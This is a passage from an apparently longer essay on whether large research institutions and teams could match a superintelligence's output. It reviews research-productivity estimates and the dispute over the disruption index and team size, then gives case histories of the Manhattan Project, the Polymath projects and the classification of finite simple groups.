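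Historical data cannot easily separate λ from β. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%. For growth to stay steady, the gain from extra researchers must cancel the rising difficulty, which requires 6.8λ = 35β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.19 fits, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.10. If the problems had become no harder, λ would have to be zero, which would mean that 18 times as many researchers achieved nothing extra. That is hard to believe, so rising difficulty probably accounts for part of the decline, but these data cannot show how much.

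Bloom and colleagues chose a λ of 1 partly because economists have not agreed on a value, and some have considered values above 1. They add that their measure of effort already gives less weight to less able researchers, who earn lower wages. They checked their main results with a λ of 0.75. Research productivity trends downward under any plausible value, which is what they wanted to establish, but an institution deciding how many people to hire needs to know the actual value of λ.

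Consider an invented field that has advanced by 2% a year while its research effort grew by 4% a year. Any pair of λ and β fits this history if β is twice λ. Suppose the field permanently employs a hundred times as many researchers as it otherwise would. Under the formula, its technology eventually becomes ten times as advanced as it would have been, whatever λ is, but a lower λ delays the gain. The technology reaches twice the level it would otherwise have had after about nine months if λ is 1, six years if λ is 0.5, and 21 years if λ is 0.25.

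In this model, low returns to headcount delay the results of a huge expansion but do not reduce them in the end. A low λ is therefore a bigger problem for an institution that wants to match a superintelligence's speed than for one that would accept the same results a generation later. The calculation assumes that the formula still holds for an expansion far larger than any on record.

### The burden of knowledge

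Researchers have to learn what others already know before they can add to it. Benjamin Jones, an economist who was not involved in the work on λ, argued in 2009 that this burden grows as knowledge accumulates. Bloom and colleagues report that he found that inventors were applying for their first patent at later ages and working in larger teams.

People can respond to a growing body of knowledge by training for longer or by specializing more narrowly. Longer training shortens careers. A scientist who begins original work at 25 and retires at 65 works for 40 years, while one who begins at 35 works for 30, so it takes a third more scientists to supply the same number of working years. Narrower specialization keeps training short but requires larger teams. Suppose a problem requires 30 years of learning and each researcher can spend ten years learning. A team of three can cover everything, and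 it contains three pairs of collaborators. If the problem comes to require 60 years of learning, the team needs six people and contains 15 pairs.

Harder problems can therefore raise coordination costs even in an institution that is run as well as before. Becker and Murphy also predicted that specialization would increase with knowledge, but in their model the specialists gain more than they lose. Benjamin Jones's argument concerns knowledge that people need before they can contribute anything new, so some of the extra specialization only compensates for the greater amount they have to learn.

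The amount researchers must learn does not have to grow in step with the number of published papers, because a good theory can replace a long list of separate facts. But inventors are getting their first patents later in life and teams are getting larger, which suggests that such theories have not kept up with the growth in research. Teams may also have grown because equipment became more expensive or communication became cheaper.

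### Harder problems, duplicated work or coordination costs

Falling output per researcher has three main explanations: the remaining problems may be harder, more people may be doing the same work, or researchers may be losing more time to coordination. Better organization can reduce duplication and coordination costs, but it cannot make the problems easier. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy's review of the evidence, finds that technological improvements require more and more research in many fields, which all three explanations would predict.

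Comparing crops gives some support to the first explanation. Research effort grew by almost the same factor for corn and soybean seeds, but research productivity fell 52-fold for corn and 19-fold for soybeans. Effort grew less for wheat than for cotton, but productivity fell more for wheat. If growth in the number of researchers were the main cause, crops with similar growth in research should have had similar declines. The differences suggest that something about each crop matters a great deal. However, four crops are a small sample, and weather and farming practice also affect yields.

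Difficulty also seems to rise at very different rates across technologies. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, estimate β at about 0.2 for chip density, 2.5 for the US economy and 6.4 for corn seeds, assuming λ is 1 and wages rise slightly faster than in their main calculation. After chip density doubles, the same percentage gain takes about 15% more researchers. It takes nearly six times as many after the economy's productivity doubles, and more than eighty times as many after corn yields double. By this measure, chips are the easiest of the three to keep improving. Research productivity in chips fell so far because the industry doubled density so many times.

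The appendix also cites work by Akcigit and Liu suggesting that drug companies increasingly repeat one another's dead ends. A company that abandons a compound has little reason to tell its competitors, so several may test the same compound and fail. One large institute could avoid this by keeping a shared record of failures, but maintaining the record and getting people to read it would replace some of the duplicated work with coordination costs. The institute might also want some duplication, since a second team sometimes succeeds where the first gave up.

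For this reason, a λ estimated for a whole field may not apply to a single organization. A field consists of many groups that mostly choose their own problems, so two groups may choose the same one. A single institute can prevent this by assigning problems, but it risks assigning everyone to the wrong ones. The GitHub estimates come from people who do work together, but most of them are volunteers writing programs whose purpose they already understand.

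A sudden expansion of research in one field would provide a cleaner test, because the remaining problems would be nearly the same just before and just after it. But the result might understate what an institution could achieve by growing gradually. Bloom and colleagues expect λ to be lower in the short run, since a field that doubles its research within a year has to hire less suitable people and put many of them on the same questions. New researchers in a field that grows gradually have time to train and to find problems that nobody else is working on.

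## Do large research teams produce a different kind of science?

To substitute for a superintelligence, an institution would have to open new fields as well as improve old ones. Counts of papers or lines of code cannot show whether large teams do both.

Teams do well by citations, the usual measure of a paper's importance. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The increasing dominance of teams in production of knowledge*, examined 19.9 million papers from five decades and 2.1 million patents. Teams typically wrote more frequently cited papers than individuals did, and their advantage grew over time. They had also begun to produce the exceptionally influential work, even where individuals had once produced it. The growing burden of knowledge may be one reason for the trend toward teams. Expensive equipment is unlikely to be the only one, because the trend was just as strong in the social sciences,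 where Wuchty and colleagues found that the share of papers written by teams rose from 17.5% in 1955 to 51.5% in 2000.

Larger teams may also attract citations just because more people know about their work. In *Towards a More Realistic Citation Model*, Milojević (2020) reproduced the distribution of citations in astronomy with a model in which a paper's chance of being cited directly is proportional to how many authors it has. Even an accurate measure of a paper's influence would not show whether it changed the direction of its field.

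### How the disruption index works

Two famous physics papers with similar numbers of citations influenced later research in different ways. One, from 1987, introduced a model of systems that drift by themselves to a point where a small disturbance can set off an avalanche. The other, from 1995, reported a Bose–Einstein condensate of sodium atoms, a state of matter physicists had predicted in the 1920s. Later researchers mostly cite the avalanche paper without also citing the papers it references, but they almost always cite the condensate paper together with the work that led to it.

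The disruption index expresses this difference as a number. Funk and Owen-Smith designed it for patents in 2017. For any given paper, it sorts later papers into three groups: *n*<sub>i</sub> papers cite the given paper but none of its references, *n*<sub>j</sub> cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and *n*<sub>k</sub> cite at least one of its references but not the paper. The index is then:

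*D* = (*n*<sub>i</sub> − *n*<sub>j</sub>) / (*n*<sub>i</sub> + *n*<sub>j</sub> + *n*<sub>k</sub>)

Suppose 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 20 cite both, and 120 cite only the references. The paper's score is (60 − 20)/200, or 0.2. A score of 1 means every later paper cites the paper but none of its references, and −1 means every later paper cites both. Researchers call papers with positive scores disruptive and those with negative scores developmental. The avalanche paper scores 0.86 and the condensate paper −0.58. A developmental paper can still be a great achievement, and the condensate paper earned a Nobel Prize.

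### Sixty-five million papers, patents and programs

*Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied the index to more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Average disruption fell with each additional team member in all three categories. From teams of one to teams of 50, it dropped by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software.

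The contrast was sharpest among the most disruptive 5% of papers, which included about 8.6% of papers by one author and 1.4% of papers by ten authors. Ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be in the most cited 5%. That is a modest gain for ten people's work, although each may have spent much less time on the paper than a sole author would have.

Small teams drew more on old and unpopular work and were recognized later, while large teams built on recent successes and attracted attention quickly. Wu and colleagues suggest that large teams need a steady stream of funding and success to pay their bills, which makes failure more damaging to them.

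More original people might prefer to work in small teams, so Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same person, using records of about 38 million researchers. A person's papers tended to be less disruptive when they had more co-authors, even after adjusting for year and field. The pattern also held after excluding self-citations, which rise from 2.9% of all citations for solo papers to about 30% for papers with 50 or more authors.

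Percentiles make these differences look larger than they are, because most papers score very close to zero. Review articles averaged −0.0009, in the bottom 46%, and the original research they reviewed averaged 0.0008, in the top 23%. That difference of 0.0017 spans about 31 percentiles. In the example with 200 later papers, moving one of them to another group changes the score by at least 0.005.

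Small teams also lost their apparent advantage when they had government funding. Among papers from 2004 to 2014 that acknowledged support from major public agencies, those by small teams were as developmental as those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may favor safe proposals, or that researchers may feel bound to plans they made to win the grant. A large institution could therefore keep its teams small and still get cautious science if every project needed approval from a committee.

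### The dispute over reference lists

A paper's score depends partly on how many references it lists. Suppose the paper that scored 0.2 had listed ten more. Ten of the 60 later papers that had counted as citing it alone also cite one of the added references, so they move into the group that cites both the paper and its references. Another 100 papers cite one of the added references but not the paper. The score falls to (50 − 30)/300, or about 0.07, although the science is the same.

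Reference lists and research teams have both grown over the decades, so a change in citing habits can look like an effect of team size. In *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli adjusted for numbers of references and citations and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. In *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025), Lin, Li and Wu replied that this analysis counted only the first five years of citations, which is too short for small teams because their work takes longer to attract notice. Using the same statistical model, they also found a rise over five years, but disruption fell with team size when they followed papers for ten years or more.

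*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) reopened the dispute in October with an analysis of 47 million papers. The average disruption score fell steeply as reference lists grew to about 30 entries, then stayed near zero. Huang and Xie shuffled the citation links at random, keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received nearly the same. The shuffling removed any real information about disruption, yet about 85% of the decline remained.

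They then deleted references at random from papers with two or more authors until the distribution of reference-list lengths at each team size matched that of solo papers. Disruption now rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years, over thirty years or with no time limit.

The deletions may have caused part of this reversal. If a paper loses 30 of its 40 references, there is a 75% chance that it loses the one it builds on most directly. Later papers that cite both the paper and that reference may then appear to cite only the paper, which makes it look disruptive. Solo papers lose no references, so this can happen only to team papers. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which predecessors remain and present the exercise as a check on the index rather than an estimate of cause and effect.

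In their own figures, papers by ten or more authors averaged 43 references in the 2010s, compared with 36 for solo papers. In the 1980s, however, solo papers averaged 25 and the largest teams' papers 22, and solo papers also had the longest lists on average in the 1970s and 1990s. These averages could hide many solo papers with short lists, where the index is most sensitive. But Wu and colleagues found the decline in every period, and longer reference lists explain it less readily in those three decades.

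Huang and Xie also proposed a one-reference index, which compares a paper with each of its references separately, using the same formula, and averages the results, so that adding a reference does not automatically lower the score. By this measure, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors.

Later that month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, objected that the new one-reference index makes almost any important paper look disruptive. Their main example is the condensate paper, which extended an experiment with rubidium atoms from earlier the same year. In their data, the original index gives the condensate paper −0.55, while the new index gives it +0.61. It scores −0.59 against the rubidium paper alone, but +0.89 and +0.96 against two much less cited papers on ways of trapping atoms. The new index averages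 the scores for individual references, so each of those two papers counts as much as the rubidium paper.

Little-cited references nearly always raise the one-reference index. Suppose a paper has 1,000 citations and one of its references has 100. At most 100 later papers can cite both, so the score for that pair is at least (900 − 100)/1,000, or 0.8, however much the paper relies on that reference. Most reference lists contain a few famous papers and many obscure ones. Huang and Xie also define a version that gives more weight to highly cited references, which could reduce this problem, but they use equal weights for their results on team size.

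Lin and colleagues found that the original index classed 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers as developmental. The one-reference index gave 106 of those 107 a positive score. This proves the new index wrong only if the original index classified those papers correctly. The history of the condensate paper supports its classification as developmental, but one case doesn't show that the other 106 were classified correctly.

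Lin and colleagues also controlled for the length of reference lists by comparing papers with exactly 20, 30 or 40 references. At each length, teams were more likely than solo authors to write papers in the most developmental 5%, especially teams of ten or more. This method is cleaner than deleting references, and the result is good evidence that list length does not explain the whole pattern. However, it covers only the developmental end of the scale. Teams' papers receive more citations, which allows scores further from zero in either direction, so teams might also be overrepresented among the most disruptive papers of a given list length.

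### Whether either index can recognize a breakthrough

Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, took up the dispute by testing eight versions of the index on 10.7 million papers. They tested whether each version could identify papers associated with major prizes and other honors, and whether it improved on a plain citation count. None of the eight passed both tests.

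All three groups in the 2026 exchange measured how often a Nobel-winning paper scores higher than an ordinary one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | Huang and Xie | Lin and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original disruption index | 73% | 78% | 53% |
| Original index, ignoring plus and minus signs | – | 89% | – |
| One-reference index | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| Number of citations | – | – | 99.9% |

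The one-reference index recognizes prizewinners very well, but counting citations works even better. Lin and colleagues made the original index much better at recognizing prizewinners by ignoring whether a score was positive or negative, even though only the sign separates disruption from development. Recognizing prizewinners is therefore better evidence that an index detects importance than that it detects disruption. Zhou and colleagues accept that prizes are a stopgap standard and want larger collections of papers that experts have judged to be disruptive.

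They also found faults in both indexes. The original index falls as reference lists grow, as Huang and Xie said, although Lin and colleagues saw no consistent trend in their own data. The one-reference index rises with list length, and this link is even stronger. It also gives review articles higher disruption scores on average than original research, which is hard to accept because reviews mostly summarize others' findings.

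Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, think the original index reflects little besides citing habits. They reanalyzed data from a study of scientists' ages and found that Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with positive scores, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. One explanation they offer is that researchers in some countries replace internationally known references with local ones. A paper can also score 0.33 from only three later papers, if two cite it without its references and one cites it with them.

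Lin, Li and Wu (2025), including one of the index's defenders, argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index measures how far a paper replaces its most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles, rather than innovation in any absolute sense. If they are right, it may be a poor guide to work that answers a new question.

Researchers can also compare team sizes without a disruption score by looking at prizes. Huang and Xie found that Nobel-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same decade and broad domain. Large teams can clearly produce breakthroughs, but these averages probably overstate their advantage. Huang and Xie tested their index on about 470 papers, and in a set that size, one paper with 1,000 authors would raise the average by about two. The domains are also very broad. One covers all the physical sciences,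 from experiments that need hundreds of people to theories that need only one. Wu and colleagues had reported that Nobel-winning papers came disproportionately from small, disruptive teams, so the result of even this simpler comparison depends on the method.

### A small difference between large and small teams

In *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, Leibel and Bornmann (2025) tested how far the result depends on researchers' choices by running every reasonable combination of them. They used only papers with complete reference data, 108,322 in total, published from 2000 to 2005 and mostly in the natural sciences and medicine. The 320 combinations covered five versions of the original index, several citation periods, and different adjustments. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 222 combinations and significantly more disruptive in 38.

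They then kept the 60 combinations they considered most defensible. These compared each author's papers with one another, adjusted for citation counts, and followed papers for at least ten years. Larger teams were significantly less disruptive in 58 of the 60 and significantly more disruptive in none.

But the effect was tiny, with even the largest estimate less than 2% of a standard deviation per additional team member. On average, papers by seven people scored about 5% of a standard deviation lower than papers by two. The gap between a typical author and one at the 90th percentile for disruption was six times as large. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of science.

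This is the most convincing estimate for the original index because it doesn't depend on one team's preferred method. It doesn't settle whether that index is better than the later one-reference index, which gives the opposite result. It also describes the average paper, so large teams could still be noticeably less likely to write the rare paper that overturns a field. The evidence supports a weak tendency for larger teams to extend existing work, but it is far too weak to show that they cannot open new directions.

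### Who is on the team

The way people work together may matter more than the size of the team. Zheng and Hou (2025) argue this in *Synergy, not size*, a study of over 14 million papers in 19 fields. They calculate a "synergy factor" for each team size, meant to capture the benefits of collaboration minus its costs, and report that it accounts for 75 to 85% of the link between team size and disruption in computer science, physics and biology.

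However, they inferred how productive each team size was from how common it was, without observing anyone collaborating. They assumed that researchers choose the team sizes that work best for them. Before they fit a smooth curve, the synergy factor for teams of *g* authors is proportional to *g*<sup>2</sup>*L*<sub>*g*</sub>, where *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is the number of papers in the field with *g* authors. In a field with equal numbers of papers by one, two and three authors, the factors are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9.

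Every chemistry paper with five authors gets the same synergy factor, whether its authors met every day or barely spoke. Within a field, the factor depends only on team size, so it can show only that disruption does not change by the same amount with each extra author, not that collaboration matters more than size. The assumption behind the factor is also doubtful, since researchers may join large teams because funders prefer them or because a long list of publications helps their careers.

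Zheng and Hou have better evidence about individual researchers. They compared otherwise similar papers with and without an author in the top 10% of the field by some measure. Disruption scores were about 0.015 higher for papers with an author who had a record of disruptive work, and about 0.015 lower for papers with a highly cited author. They report that scores were 561% higher for papers with any kind of leading author, but the baseline was very small.

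*The golden cage of science* (2026) reports that large teams can be as disruptive as small ones when the first and last authors have similar prestige. In many fields, the first author does most of the work and the last author runs the laboratory. Disruption falls as the prestige gap between them widens, even in teams of two. Teams whose members have collaborated more in the past are also less disruptive, possibly because their members know the same things. A permanent institute could respond by moving people between teams, though each move would slow the work while the newcomers caught up.

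### Putting more people on the same problem

Suppose a physicist writes a theoretical paper alone that opens a new direction, then joins forty colleagues to build a detector that confirms the theory. A comparison of the physicist's own papers would count this as a fall in disruption with team size. But the two projects also differed in kind, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have turned out with a team of a different size.

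Wu and colleagues tried to account for such differences by adjusting for topic and for the number of figures in a paper, since experimental papers usually have more. They concluded that the type of work explained only a small part of the pattern. But two papers on the same topic can involve very different tasks, and researchers choose their collaborators after seeing what the task requires. Huang and Xie state that their study also does not estimate the effect of adding an author. Leibel and Bornmann point out that small teams may be more common in countries or institutions that support risky research, which could explain small teams' slight advantage.

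The data also leave out many failures. Most of these studies exclude papers that nobody has cited, which by Huang and Xie's figures removes 39% of solo papers but only 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors. Projects that never led to a paper are missing too. Someone deciding how many people to put on a problem needs to know what share of all attempts succeed, including those that came to nothing.

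A funder could test the effect of team size directly. It could approve a set of projects, give a random half of them money for five more researchers, and ask experts who don't know which projects got the money to judge the results ten years later. But the result would apply to teams rather than whole institutions. An institute with 10,000 researchers could divide them into 2,000 teams of five, and all their papers would count as the work of small teams. If small teams turn out to be more original, a large institution could benefit, as long as its teams did not all choose the same few problems.

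## Case histories of large scientific collaborations

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Because turnover was high, about half a million people had worked on it by August 1945, according to *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), which draws on the project's personnel records. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, had at most a couple of thousand people, less than 2% of the peak workforce. Most of the others built and ran the plants that made the explosive material. The project cost about $2.2 billion in total, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history.

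Small groups had already done much of the basic physics. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that uranium nuclei split when struck by neutrons. Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch calculated that the split released an enormous amount of energy. Enrico Fermi had split uranium in 1934 without realizing it. By March 1940 physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had shown that slow neutrons split the rare form uranium-235. In 1941 a British committee estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb. That same year, chemists at Berkeley showed that a new element, plutonium, split even more readily.

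President Roosevelt approved the full Manhattan Project program in December 1942, and the first test explosion followed about two and a half years later. At the start, scientists still did not know some important facts, including whether plutonium gave off enough neutrons to keep a chain reaction going. The project is therefore strong evidence that a huge organization can quickly turn a recent discovery into a working device, but much weaker evidence that such an organization could have made the discovery.

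### Several routes to the same material

Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is very hard. In May 1942 the scientific leaders of the US atomic bomb project had four possible ways to produce the material they needed. They could separate uranium-235 by forcing a gas through a fine barrier, by spinning it in centrifuges or by deflecting charged atoms with magnets, or they could make plutonium in a reactor. They couldn't tell which would work best, so they recommended pursuing all four. Six months later they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and went straight to full-scale plants for the other three.

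This duplication was deliberate. If each of three methods had an independent 40% chance of working in time, pursuing all three would give a 78% chance that at least one did. The teams also needed little from one another, so running them side by side added little delay.

The planned increase in output from the magnetic method came more from better design than from the number of units. Gosling reports that one of the laboratory instruments available in 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate a gram of uranium-235. The plant that Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley helped to design was meant to separate 100 grams a day with 2,000 units, or one gram per unit every 20 days. On paper, better design made each unit about 500,000 times as fast, and using 2,000 units multiplied output by another 2,000. The actual plant fell well short of this plan at first.

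None of the methods for enriching uranium was good enough alone. Part of the solution was liquid thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes between a hot and a cold wall. A government committee had decided in 1940 that the method was not worth pursuing, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, brought it to the attention of the project's head, General Leslie Groves, in April 1944. Groves ordered a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. His deputy, Kenneth Nichols, then worked out a schedule for passing partly enriched uranium from one plant to another until it was pure enough for a bomb. A single central office with authority over all uranium research might have ended Abelson's work years before anyone needed it.

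### A neglected idea at Los Alamos

The simplest bomb design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another. The alternative was implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. The head of ordnance at Los Alamos gave implosion a low priority, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer ran the first tests in relative obscurity. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that a much faster squeeze would be more even and need less plutonium. The idea excited Oppenheimer, and he assigned more people to implosion.

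In July 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon the plutonium gun because plutonium from reactors contained an impurity that would set the bomb off too early. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, with one division to design the bomb and another to develop the explosives, and the laboratory successfully tested an implosion bomb a year later. A few people had supplied the idea and its main improvement, and a large laboratory then made it work far faster than they could have. But the laboratory fully supported implosion only after its preferred plan had failed.

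The Manhattan Project coordinated work differently at different sites. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted that scientists exchange ideas freely, and a committee of group leaders kept the divisions in touch. At the production plants, secrecy rules confined workers to their own jobs, and many learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The plants' system was much like modular design, since workers could run a machine well without knowing what its product was for.

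Spare capacity also helped when the parts didn't work together as planned. The first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut itself down soon after starting in September 1944, because one of its by-products absorbed too many neutrons. DuPont's engineers had built in extra fuel tubes, although some of the scientists thought this too cautious. Filling them solved the problem.

### A proof by 27 people

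In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked whether a large group could solve a problem that does not naturally split into many subtasks (quoted in Michael Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*). *Massively Collaborative Mathematics* reports that Gowers hoped for a solution "with no single individual having to think all that hard", because the hard thinking would be spread over many linked brains. He invited anyone to take part on his blog and called the project Polymath.

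The first problem was to find a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem implies that if a noughts-and-crosses board is three squares wide and has enough dimensions, a player who marks even 1% of the squares must complete a line. Mathematicians already had a difficult proof that used ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Gowers wanted one that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

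Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 substantive comments totaling 170,000 words (Gowers and Nielsen, in Open Access News, 2009). One of the first to comment was a high school teacher from Arizona (Mathematical Association of America, 2009). Within six weeks the group had a convincing outline of a proof, though writing it up took several more months.

This format could not have grown much larger. At 200 words a minute, which is fast for mathematics, reading all the comments takes about 14 hours. If a hundred times as many people had each written as much, the reading would have taken over 1,400 hours, more than the 888 hours in those 37 days. Like the people in the puzzle experiments, the participants knew from the start that there was an answer to find. Emmanuel Kowalski, a mathematician who joined a later Polymath project, thought the project was closer to an ordinary collaboration than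 to Gowers's vision, except that anyone could join at any time.

### How the gap between primes fell from 70 million to 246

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but the twin prime conjecture claims that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by only 2, as 17 and 19 do. Before 2013, nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs lie within any fixed distance of each other. In May of that year Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved it for a distance of 70 million. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (D.H.J. Polymath, 2014) is an account by the people who then improved his result.

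Zhang's proof uses patterns of numbers. In the pattern *n*, *n* + 2, *n* + 4, one number is always a multiple of 3, so all three are prime only when *n* = 3. In the pattern *n*, *n* + 2, *n* + 6, there is no prime that always divides one of the numbers, and mathematicians call patterns of this kind admissible. Zhang showed that any admissible pattern with 3,500,000 members contains at least two primes for infinitely many values of *n*. Zhang had such a pattern less than 70 million wide, so infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart.

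Mathematicians could therefore lower the bound either by finding a narrower pattern with the same number of members or by proving that fewer members are enough. Zhang had left both to others. Within about three weeks, several people had reduced the bound to 59,470,640 just by finding narrower patterns. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, found another improvement after a few minutes' work and kept coming back to the problem. In June he and others turned the effort into the eighth Polymath project.

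| When | Who | Members the pattern needs | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | Zhang, alone | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 |
| Summer 2013 | Polymath | 632 | 4,680 |
| Autumn 2013 | James Maynard, alone | 105 | 600 |
| Spring 2014 | Polymath, with Maynard | 50 | 246 |

The project split into five groups that worked like a production line. Two groups improved different estimates of how evenly primes are distributed. A third combined these estimates, a fourth used the result to reduce the number of members a pattern needed, and a fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. An improvement by any group soon produced a new record, and for several weeks the project set one almost every day. Eventually, a few lines of code could turn a better estimate into a new bound, so the groups barely had to talk to one another to combine their results.

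The paper was 163 pages long, and Tao noted that nobody had needed to understand the whole argument during the research. Wouter Castryck, a co-author who helped look for narrow patterns, admitted that he did not understand every detail. Someone still had to check the whole paper, so Kowalski went through it line by line and repeated the calculations. He found one minor mistake, and the referees found a few more. Kowalski warned that a paper of this length could contain serious errors if its authors worked independently without a strong guide like Tao.

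While the group was finishing the paper, Maynard announced a bound of 600. He had been reading the group's posts, but meant to avoid working on anything too close to the project. Then he went back to an idea he had tried several months earlier for modifying a sieve, a method of detecting primes, and saw how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped him. The new sieve did not need the distribution estimates, which were the hardest part of both Zhang's proof and the group's work. Tao had been reaching similar conclusions independently.

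Maynard joined the group, which made his computer code faster, ran it on more powerful machines and found further improvements to the sieve. After about eight months the bound was 246. Stadlmann (2026) points out in *Bounded gaps between primes* that this result relies only on an older and simpler theorem about how primes are distributed. Maynard's idea had made much of the group's summer work unnecessary for bounding the gap between two primes, but that work did help with gaps among three or more primes. In August 2026 Stadlmann, working alone, adapted the newer estimates to lower the bound to 240, days before AI systems lowered it to 186, according to the Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026).

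Zhang's proof that there was any bound was a bigger advance than the group's work to lower it. The group made the largest numerical improvement, dividing Zhang's bound by about 15,000, while Maynard divided the group's bound by about eight. But many of the group's early gains were easy because Zhang had not tried to make the bound small. The group could improve each part of Zhang's proof because everyone could see what the parts were. Nobody could have assigned a sixth group to find Maynard's sieve, because nobody knew it existed.

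The group still did something that its members would probably not have done separately. Philippe Michel, who contributed to one of the distribution estimates, thought he and his colleagues would most likely have forgotten their improvement without a project to give it to. Andrew Sutherland, another participant, thought the problem suited the format unusually well. It was famous enough to attract volunteers, it had a number that measured progress, and it split into nearly independent parts. The project also had a leader who could follow all of the parts.

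Tao shelved a long research project to participate, and younger mathematicians worried that hiring committees would give them little credit for their contributions to a group paper. An institute that paid people to collaborate could remove the second problem, but its best researchers would still have to give up other work.

### What the solitary mathematicians owed to others

Zhang and Maynard each worked alone on their own step, but both built on earlier work. Zhang revived and modified methods that Enrico Bombieri, Étienne Fouvry, John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec had developed in the 1980s. He combined them with a more recent method by Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım, who had already shown that the gap would be at most 16 if an unproved conjecture about primes were true. Maynard modified their sieve. All the people whose results these proofs needed could be counted as a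 large collaboration that lasted for decades without a manager.

This supports the view of Weyl, and of Evans and colleagues, that much intelligence is already collective. Tao's independent discovery of the new sieve also supports it, because it suggests that more than one person could have found the sieve in 2013. If so, a larger number of people who knew the subject that well might have found it sooner.

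But Maynard and Tao each combined other people's ideas in his own head, as we would expect if the one-mind argument is right, and nobody has shown that a committee could have done the same. An institution that wanted more advances like Maynard's would probably do better to train many people deeply in the same field and give them time to think than to divide the work into small tasks.

### A proof spread over a hundred authors

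The classification of finite simple groups is the best example of a deep theorem that no single person proved. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of symmetry, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem lists all of them, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, which runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred papers. Most of the papers appeared between the mid-1950s and 2004.

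The proof of the classification of finite simple groups could be divided among many authors because it uses a smallest counterexample. It supposes that some finite simple group is missing from the list, takes the smallest such group and shows that it cannot exist. Because that group is the smallest one missing, every simple group smaller than it is on the list. Authors could assume this in their own case without waiting for colleagues to finish theirs, so the assumption worked like a fixed interface between modules. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein also set out a 16-step plan for finishing the proof, which guided the field somewhat as a manager would.

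Small teams made some of the steps that opened the way for everyone else. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved in 255 pages that every finite simple group with an odd number of elements has a prime number of elements, and many others then built on their methods. Even so, the classification is better evidence than the prime-gaps story that a community can complete an argument too long for anyone to hold in mind, although it took about half a century.

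Checking the whole proof was harder than checking any single paper in it. Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but one long manuscript, on what mathematicians call quasithin groups, was unfinished and had gaps. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a replacement of more than 1,200 pages in 2004. Many mathematicians had used the theorem for about twenty years while its proof had a known gap.

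Even very careful authors cannot remove this risk from a proof with so many parts. If each of 500 papers has a 99.9% chance of containing no serious error, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 61%. At 99% per paper, it is less than 1%. Most errors can be repaired, but only by people who understand the surrounding argument, and the experts on the classification were growing old. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore began a second, simpler proof, whose first volume appeared in 1994. Another solution is to write proofs that a computer can check, as a team led by Georges Gonthier did for the Feit–Thompson proof in 2012 after six years of work.

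### Two colliders, one of them unfinished

Famous collaborations make large projects look more successful than they are, because historians write less about failures. Suppose that five of twenty large projects succeed, and that historians write about all five successes but only two of the fifteen failures. A reader of those histories would think that 71% of large projects succeed, when the true figure is 25%. Polymath is a small example. *Massive collaboration in maths* (ThatsMaths, 2019) reports that 15 more formal projects had followed the first by 2019. Few of them are as well known as the two described above, and several stalled when the early ideas ran into obstacles and people lost interest.

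The Manhattan Project could easily have failed too. In late 1942 DuPont thought it unlikely that anyone could mass-produce plutonium by 1945. Germany and Japan also tried to develop a bomb and failed to produce one. Two particle colliders allow a closer comparison, because one country abandoned its machine while an international laboratory finished a similar one.

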